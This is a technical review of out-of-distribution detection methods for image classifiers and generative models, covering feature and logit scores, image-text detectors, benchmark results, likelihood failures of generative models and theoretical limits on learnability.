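ODIN adjusts each pixel to make the network more confident in its answer, the reverse of an adversarial attack. The method relies on confidence rising more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It finds the direction of each adjustment with a backward pass, which traces the effect of each pixel back through the network. It then runs a second forward pass on the altered image. The whole process takes about three times as long as plain classification. Software built only to run trained networks often cannot do backward passes.

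### Scores from the features

An image may have features unlike those of any training image and still get a confident label. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far its features lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary within a class. For independent features, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 10, but 25 when it is 1. For the ResNet-50, the averages and the matrix contain about 6 million numbers, which take up 25 megabytes. The score is best suited to classes that each form a single cloud of roughly the same shape. A newer version first scales every feature vector to the same length, which helps considerably on ImageNet.

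The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to its $k$-th closest neighbour. The features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images amount to 2.6 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes. Comparing a new image with all of them takes 2.6 billion multiplications, about two-thirds as many as the classifier itself uses. Keeping only a sample of the images, or using an index that skips most comparisons, reduces this computation. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, propose a compromise. They group the training images into clusters, store the lowest and highest value of each monitored feature in each cluster, and count how many of a new image's features fall outside those limits.

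ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Training features mostly vary along a limited number of directions. If the columns of $P$ are those directions, and $h$ is measured from a suitable centre, ViM computes the length of what remains, $r=\lVert h-PP^{\top}h\rVert$, and treats it as the logit of an extra class:

$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

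The developer sets the constant $\alpha$ from the training data to put the remainder on the same scale as the real logits. An image scores as strange if it has a large remainder or low logits.

Activation shaping alters a classifier's features before computing a score such as energy. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed maximum, because unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few extreme values that raise the logits. Suppose a logit is the sum of four features. A familiar image with features of 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets a logit of 8, and an unfamiliar one with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 7 gets 8.5. With a cap of 3, the familiar image's logit stays at 8 and the unfamiliar image's falls to 4.5. ASH instead removes an image's smallest features, often most of the total, and may rescale the rest. Both methods rerun only the layers after the altered one. If the system takes its label from the original features, its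 classification accuracy does not change.

| Score | Stored from training | Extra work per image (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy | Nothing | Almost none |
| ODIN | Two tuned settings | A backward pass and a second forward pass |
| Mahalanobis | Class averages and a covariance matrix | About 6 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of the training images | Up to 2.6 billion multiplications |
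| ViM | Main directions and one constant | Up to about 4 million multiplications |
| ReAct | One maximum value | Last layer again, about 2 million multiplications |
| ASH | The share to remove | The layers after the altered one |

These operation counts indicate running times only roughly. Apart from ODIN and an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search, every score adds well under 1% to the classifier's arithmetic, so better detection with this group of detectors need not noticeably slow the system.

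### Training with examples of outliers

Developers can also prepare a network for detection during training. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images that belong to none of the classes and trains the network to be uncertain about them:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim \text{out}}\,\ell\big(f(x'),u\big).$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. The method adds no computation at test time, since the system still uses an ordinary confidence score. It assumes that later outliers will resemble the training outliers, at least in the features that distinguish them from the known classes.

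*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) tested outlier exposure on a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure improved detection for most datasets of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, and by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed, so improving detection this way can make a classifier less robust. A network trained to give low confidence to a wide range of images may also give low confidence to a blurred photograph of a dog.

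Adding a "none of these" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in the "other" class.

Some methods change the training loss but need no outlier examples. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, Macêdo (2022) designed replacements for the usual loss that keep classification accurate and allow unfamiliar images to be detected using only a score that is quick to compute.

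### Detectors that use the names of things

Image-text models such as CLIP convert both a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how well they match. Let $a(x,t)=e^{\cos(x,t)/\tau}$ be the strength of the match between image $x$ and name $t$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and $\tau$ is a temperature. Maximum Concept Matching, or MCM, applies the softmax score to the names of the known classes:

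$$S_{\text{MCM}} = 1-\max_c \frac{a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{j} a(x,t_j)}.$$

This method assumes that an unfamiliar picture will not match one known name much better than the others. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) report results for a mid-sized CLIP model with the 1,000 ImageNet names. They use FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. It was 31% for pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist and 57% for textures. Their own method averages scores from several layers of the network, all from the same forward pass. It lowered the rate for textures to 26% but raised it from 37% to 46% for SUN, a collection of scenes.

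NegLabel adds names of things outside the known classes. If $\hat t_m$ are these negative names, the score is their share of the total match:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c)+\sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}.$$

This works if the list names the unfamiliar object or something close to it. As with outlier exposure, the developer has to guess which unfamiliar objects will appear, but can use words instead of pictures and doesn't have to retrain the model. The name embeddings can be computed in advance, so even a long list adds little computation. A system that classifies images with a different network would also have to run the image-text model.

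### How OpenOOD compares detectors

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because they use different networks, test images and settings. OpenOOD tests every post-hoc method on the same trained networks and image sets. It reports FPR95 and AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image is scored as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Version 1.5 covers 40 methods on four benchmarks, two built on CIFAR and two on ImageNet.

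OpenOOD divides unfamiliar images into near and far. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, objects from the related collection CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far. Near images are usually harder to detect because they share more features with the known classes. OpenOOD also includes a test called full-spectrum detection, in which a blurred photo of a dog still counts as familiar, so detectors lose points for flagging it. In the standard tests, Zhang and colleagues found that no method consistently beat the others and that rankings could change a lot between datasets.

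*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on many of the collections that OpenOOD and other benchmarks use. The table shows the best result on each collection for EVA02-L, a large network and the most accurate of the eight ImageNet classifiers tested.

| Unfamiliar images | Best FPR95 (%) | Best AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 99.8 |
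| NINCO | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8 | 96.2 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 94.1 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 92.7 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2 | 83.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 | 84.2 |

A developer should expect worse results than these, because the best detector in the table was chosen after the test. Seven detectors had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of the 15 collections in the full comparison, and the length-adjusted Mahalanobis distance came first on seven of the collections. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories, before it specialised in the 1,000 standard ones. ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21k, so EVA02-L had probably already trained on its "new" classes.

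Several test collections mistakenly include images of the 1,000 known classes. This can make detectors look worse than they are, because correctly accepting such an image counts as an error. The best FPR95 on a combined set of 2,715 checked images from 11 older collections was 12.2%.

### Rankings that depend on the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier investigated why detector rankings change so much. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They trained VGG-13 from scratch with three different methods and fine-tuned the transformer from an existing model, using CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet. They also replaced the near and far categories with three groups based on how far apart CLIP places the collections. For each group, they used statistical tests to find which scores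 were indistinguishable from the best.

On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were best at detecting near images. Scores based on where an image's features lie relative to the class averages or the boundaries between classes became more competitive as the images grew less familiar. On the transformer, the best scores for the middle and far groups mostly measured how poorly an image's features could be reconstructed from the main directions of the training data, as ViM partly does. On both networks, softmax-type scores were best at recognising mistakes on familiar images.

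The way the images were grouped affected which scores did best. When they were divided only into near and far, eight scores tied for best on the far images for the CIFAR-100 transformer. When they were divided into three groups, one score led on the middle group and two others led on the farthest. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study of 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipes. None of the 21 detectors in that study was best for every recipe.

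Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose choosing detectors from the geometry of the trained network. In many well-trained classifiers, the features of each class shrink towards their average and line up with the last layer's weights, a pattern called neural collapse. They trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to predict from measurements of this pattern which detectors would do well. For new ResNet-18 networks, the model produced a shortlist of about eight detectors without using any unfamiliar images. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the best detector on the shortlist reduced the performance gap to the best of all 22 by 55 to 80%.

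This comparison is between the best of about eight detectors and a single detector. A random list of the same length, judged in the same way, also reduced the gap, by about 30% for near images, 61% for the middle group and 44% for far ones. The measurements therefore contain useful information, but much of the reported gain comes from taking the best of several detectors. The user still has to pick one detector from the list, and the study gives no method for choosing it. On ImageNet networks and transformers, random lists did about as well as the predicted ones. The study also did not measure running time.

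### Red ink and black ink

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found an exception to the expectation that unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data more closely. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether 40 detection methods could spot photographs with ink or charts. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ink.

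The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Anthony and colleagues suggest that detectors likewise miss things that do not resemble what the network has learned to detect.

Photographs with red marks might have differed in other ways from those with black marks, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally. Most methods still detected charts in lesion-like colours better. In another test, they added small squares to chest X-rays given to networks trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright. The Mahalanobis AUROC was an average of 6.3% lower when the squares were dark instead of bright. When they trained the networks on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect than bright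 ones. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what the network learned, since both tests used the same kind of squares.

The Mahalanobis formula may explain this, because it gives less weight to deviations along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and colour differences between the marks tended to lie along such directions. Across the real ink and chart photographs, the average AUROC of feature-based methods fell by 7.1 percentage points when the colour was unlike that of the lesions, compared with 1.5 points for methods based on the network's output or last features. Anthony and colleagues used the charts to identify the five most colour-sensitive directions, and removing these narrowed the gap for ink in several feature-based methods. Varying the colours during training did not help reliably, and strong variation lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points.

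Output-based methods are not the better choice overall, despite their smaller fall. Eight of the 17 feature-based methods had an AUROC above 90% for charts in lesion-like colours, while none of the 13 output-based methods reached 77% for charts of either kind. For ink in other colours, however, the best method of each type scored about 75%. All these figures use the best settings for each method, so a developer who has no examples of the marks would probably do worse. The effect of colour applies mainly to marks that are hard to detect. Charts that covered more than a tenth of the picture were easy to spot in any colour.

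### New classes inside ImageNet

Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from other collections, which may also differ in camera, style or image quality. A detector could score well by noticing those differences rather than the unfamiliar subject. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for unfamiliar objects among the mislabeled pictures in ImageNet's own test set. One example is a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled as an electric ray.

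An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these, using a description from the language model GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. They agreed that 655 images showed an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes, 962 showed a known class, and 980 were too unclear to use.

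The best pairing of ImageNet classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of the 655 images as familiar at the usual threshold, and the best result for ResNet-50 was 80.2%. The margin of error is below four points, so the collection's small size cannot explain the difference from NINCO's 16.9%. These images make up about 1.3% of the test set, a realistic base rate. EVA02-L with its best detector would catch about 229 of them and raise about 2,400 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 12 would be real.

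Image-text models did better when they had suitable negative names. The table shows the FPR95 for SigLIP2-g, one of the best of the eight tested, and the average over all eight.

| Names available to the detector | SigLIP2-g (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only, best score | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Plus 5,000 dictionary terms | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Plus close relatives of each class, from a language model | 51.3 | 58.6 |
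| Plus the correct names of the 655 images | 6.0 | 13.8 |

The dictionary terms helped little because NegLabel selects them for being unlike the known classes, while the hard images show close relatives of those classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' image features are good enough and that the missing names are the main obstacle. The last row supports this, but no one could use that detector in practice because its list comes from the answers. The language model's lists may also have a small advantage because descriptions from a language model helped decide which images entered the collection.

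### Unfamiliar features and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix the underlying problem, which is that a classifier learns features that separate its classes from one another, and these may not separate its classes from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that detection by Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

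To estimate how well any feature-based score could perform, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features, using labelled examples of both. No real detector has this advantage, yet the classifier still failed to separate the harder collections fully. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. This shortfall limits detectors that draw one flat boundary through the features, but a nearest-neighbour score can follow a curved one, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible.

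The test also showed that detectors often make poor use of the information available. Keeping only the most useful directions for each collection raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so a developer would have to know what kind of outlier to expect in order to choose the directions.

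Logit-based scores have a different fault, because they measure uncertainty about which class is right. A network has good reason to be unsure about an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows both a desk and a computer. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, the logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold.

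More training data would not necessarily help detect unfamiliar images. One approach measures how much uncertainty about the network's parameters remains after training, for example by comparing several networks. With unlimited data from the known classes, this uncertainty would disappear, even though the network could still encounter unfamiliar objects. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

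Fi-ImageNet-1k shows the difference between the two aims especially clearly. Its images come from ImageNet's own test set, and the same collection process probably put similar mistakes into the training set. A perfect test of whether an image came from the training distribution should therefore accept these images, even though someone who wants to know whether the label can be right should reject them.

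### Flagging likely errors instead

Many users need to know whether to trust a classifier's answer, not which distribution the image came from, and uncertainty between known classes helps them judge this. FD-Shifts, an earlier benchmark that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier build on, treats OOD detection as part of failure detection, along with detecting mistakes on familiar inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also argues that testing both together is more realistic, and notes that current measures mostly treat them separately.

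A detector that is better at finding images from new classes can be worse at catching errors overall. Suppose a system receives 950 familiar images, of which it misclassifies 80, and 50 images from new classes, which it always gets wrong. It can pass 130 images to a person. Detector A flags all 50 new-class images and 80 familiar ones at random, so it catches about 57 errors. Detector B flags only 25 of the new-class images but 60 of the misclassified familiar ones, so it catches 85. A is the better OOD detector, but the error rate on the images the system still answers is 8.4% with A and 5.2% with B.

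This reply also changes how to interpret some of the failures that Li and colleagues report. One test used a language classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The logit-based scores accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI, a different collection for the same task. The same three answers apply to SNLI, so accepting an example is a mistake only if the classifier gets it wrong. The results on skin lesions also support this reply. Across ink colours, the Mahalanobis score's success at detection correlated only weakly (0.39) with the loss of accuracy that the ink caused.

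However, the reply does not address confident errors. If a network labels an image of an aeroplane as a dog with 99% probability, the image is both unfamiliar and misclassified, and the softmax score fails to flag it as either. Any image in Fi-ImageNet-1k that a detector accepts is also misclassified, because none of the 1,000 labels fits it.

No single score clearly serves both aims. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no method beat softmax across all sources of failure, and another, limited to OOD detection, in which feature-based scores led. Using both kinds of score takes little computation, since they need only one forward pass. Li and colleagues added the softmax and Mahalanobis scores, which improved texture detection for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. No combination of scores can separate images with identical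 features.

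## Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

A classifier's scores cannot distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one with the same features. A generative model learns from the whole image and estimates the probability density $p(x)$ of its training data, which is the probability per unit of volume around each possible image $x$. A simple way to detect unfamiliar images is to train the model on normal images and flag any new image with a low density. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994 as a check on neural networks. It needs neither labels nor examples of outliers.

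### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with three types of model. They trained each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the density (usually called the likelihood) that it assigned to images of house numbers from SVHN.

Their main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow. It uses an invertible network $f$ to turn an image into a list of equally many numbers, which training pushes towards a standard Gaussian distribution $p_z$. The likelihood is

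$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. PixelCNN instead predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities. The third type, a variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short code and gives only an approximate likelihood.

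The table shows Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or about 2,290 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. PixelCNN and the autoencoder also gave SVHN higher likelihoods. Averaging five separately trained Glow models took five times the computation and hardly changed the result. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not rate CIFAR-10 images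 as more likely than SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, which accounted for SVHN's advantage in Glow. But when they trained a version of Glow that stretches the space equally for every image, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

### High density with almost no probability

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its log density is

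$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2,\qquad d=3072,$$

which is highest at the centre, where $x=0$. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, and almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 units out.

Now suppose that unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in each dimension. Their squared distance averages 768, so their log density is higher than that of typical samples by

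$$\tfrac12(3072-768)=1152\ \text{nats}.$$

The Gaussian would still practically never produce such an input. These inputs lie half as far from the centre, and halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, or about $e^{2129}$, which far outweighs the gain of $e^{1152}$ in density.

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that something similar happens with images. If the unfamiliar data $q$ and the training data $p^*$ share a mean $x_0$ and have covariance matrices $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$, a second-order approximation gives

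$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

For the Gaussian, the second derivative is $-1$ in every dimension and the variances differ by $-0.75$, which gives 1,152 again. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10, but its variance is 11 to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. For the version of Glow with constant stretching, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's parameters are.

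The approximation is crude, but its other predictions also held. Reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour scored just 0.589 bits per dimension under the model trained on CIFAR-10.

### The same data in other coordinates

A better density model might not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on the units and coordinates that describe the data. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses each input, then

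$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big)=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm. The probability density is the same for every size if the tiles are measured by side length. If they are measured by area, the largest tiles have a third of the density of the smallest, because a small change in side length changes the area of a large tile more. If they are measured by the logarithm of the side length, the largest tiles have three times the density of the smallest. A detector that flags low-density inputs would therefore flag large tiles, small tiles or neither, depending on the measurement, even though the tiles are the same.

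Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, one can choose coordinates in which every input has the same density, or in which densities follow any chosen ranking. They also construct an image with a few white pixels among thousands of near-black ones. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but their colour values fall in such a narrow range that their density matches that of the near-black pixels. A density test flags only one dark shade of grey. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another example, in which a search for low-density events fails after a change of variables.

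The result shows that low density cannot define an anomaly, because whether an object is unusual should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it. It does not prove that density fails on ordinary pixels, since nobody chooses image coordinates to defeat a detector.

### Testing for typical likelihoods

In 2019 the same group proposed flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. The test of Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, takes a batch of $M$ images and raises an alarm when

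$$\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|>\epsilon.$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from drawing many batches of held-out normal images and measuring how far each batch's average $-\log p$ is from $\hat H$. In the Gaussian example, the test easily catches the low-variance inputs, since the log density of normal samples has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats.

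The test assumes that unfamiliar images have an unusually high or low likelihood. An input with a value of 55.4 in one dimension and zero in all the others has exactly the typical log density, so the test accepts it, although no real sample would look like that. The test distinguished the image collections in several of the difficult pairs, but its success on the same pair varied greatly between generative models.

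Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to the reasoning behind typicality. For a long series of flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75% heads. It leaves out the all-heads sequence, even though that is the single most likely one. Replacing any one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. So a set can be small and hold nearly all the probability without everything outside it being anomalous.

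They suggest that the real fault is estimation error. If CIFAR-10's source would never produce a house number, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 without error. But a small error can make a model rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar group, spread evenly. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99\times10^{-6}$ of each familiar one. Yet the model's average log-likelihood on familiar images falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the images it generates are familiar. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

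This would explain why a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give low likelihood to particular unfamiliar images and found that its likelihoods for familiar images could stay high. That is good evidence that the same type of model can do better, though this training isn't possible when nobody knows what the unfamiliar images will be.

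The dispute is not settled. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the typicality explanation and report success with a test based on it. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, and Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise would give every image a non-zero density. On either account, a high likelihood on held-out normal images is not evidence that the model will detect unusual images well.

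### Comparing with a background model

Another repair divides one density by another. A change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio does not depend on how the data are described. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses the score

$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\log p_{\text{background}}(x)-\log p(x),$$

where a higher score means a less familiar input. The background model has the same design but learns from randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations should destroy the meaningful content while keeping general statistics, such as large areas of plain background. An image that is easy for both models then no longer looks especially normal. The method improved detection on images and on DNA sequences.

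If $p_{\text{background}}$ were the true distribution of the unfamiliar inputs, no other test would do better. But the developer has to guess that distribution, and a bad guess can ruin the test. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on altered inputs fail for certain kinds of unfamiliar data. Using density alone also involves a guess, because Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that density is the optimal score if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the whole space. Images of house numbers are not spread that way, since nearly all images drawn uniformly from pixel space look like static.

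An ordinary image compressor can also serve as the background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images tend to get high likelihoods, and corrects for this with the size of the losslessly compressed file. If $L(x)$ is that size in bits per dimension, the score is

$$S_{\text{complexity}}(x)=-\tfrac1d\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

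Suppose the compressor needs 5.0 bits per dimension for a photograph and 2.9 for a house number. With Glow's averages, the photograph scores $3.46-5.0=-1.54$ and the house number scores $2.39-2.9=-0.51$. A higher score means a more unusual image, so the method now rates the house number as more unusual than the photograph. The method assumes that a generative model improves on a general compressor more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

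These fixes add different amounts of computation. A typicality test adds almost none beyond computing the likelihood, the complexity score also requires compressing the image once, and a trained background model roughly doubles the computation. All of them require running a generative model alongside any classifier, whereas most scores based on a classifier's own outputs add almost no computation.

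### Scores from diffusion models

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to recover clean images from noisy ones. A common detector adds noise to an input, lets the denoiser $D$ remove it, and measures the error:

$$S_{\text{rec}}(x)=\big\lVert x-D(x+\sigma\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. This assumes that the model restores familiar inputs more accurately. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) needs only one denoising step and reports results as good as or better than those of older methods on three collections of tabular data.

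The assumption can fail on images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, report that diffusion models may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. For example, a plain wall is easy to restore whether or not the model has seen one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that calculating the likelihood exactly does not help either, since diffusion likelihoods have the same limitations as earlier ones.

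Newer scores therefore use information beyond the error. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the denoiser's estimate, which describes how much variation there is among the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. DUO combines the reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features. Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC about six percentage points above the strongest competing methods, with much less computation. The faster detector was also the better one in this case, although the result comes from the method's own developers.

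Other work changes what the diffusion model learns. Järve and colleagues trained one on the features of a ResNet-18 instead of on pixels, to test whether using pixels causes the problem. This brings back the weakness of classifier features, because the diffusion model cannot detect differences that the ResNet has discarded. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) estimates the joint likelihood of an input and another model's prediction for it. In a scientific prediction task, this likelihood was clearly correlated with the prediction error, but only after long training.

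### What detection can guarantee

Every repair works for some unfamiliar inputs and fails for others, and there are proofs that this is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues show that for practically any score, even one computed from the true density, there are other distributions that it cannot distinguish from the familiar one better than by chance. This is because a score reduces each image to a single number, and a distribution of different images can be built to have the same distribution of scores. For example, every sample from a round two-dimensional Gaussian can be moved onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, which leaves its density under the Gaussian unchanged. The samples then form a line instead of a cloud, but a test based on density has an AUROC of 0.5.

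They also show that a less accurate density model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a more accurate one when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. They treated one trained Glow model as the true source of the data and partially trained a second Glow on its samples. With photographs of celebrities as the unfamiliar images, the first model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the second 0.98.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when any training procedure could succeed. Let $A(S)$ be the detector that procedure $A$ produces from a set $S$ of $n$ familiar examples. Let $R_D(h)$ be the expected loss of detector $h$ in situation $D$, a particular mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if, for every $D$ in the set,

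$$\mathbb E_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_D(h)\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to0.$$

With enough familiar examples, the procedure must perform nearly as well as the best detector in the available class $\mathcal H$, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

No non-trivial class of detectors can learn from familiar examples alone to make the best decisions in every possible situation, because familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. If an image could come from either source, the best decision depends on how common it is among unfamiliar inputs, and familiar examples contain no information about that.

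Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for model classes of limited flexibility, which normally include networks of a fixed size. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap might contain unfamiliar images or familiar ones that have not appeared yet. For the standard networks and scores they study, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images of a fixed size meet the first condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee has no practical value on its own.

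The more useful positive result is for "far" inputs, which lie at least a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. If the input space is also bounded and closed and the familiar classes are themselves learnable, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible performance as the data grow. For "near" inputs, the two distributions may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave the question open. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the theory to the measures experimenters commonly use and again found both impossibility results and exceptions.

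Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the situation. Even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It becomes learnable if there is also a minimum distance between the two, or if either has a suitably smooth density.

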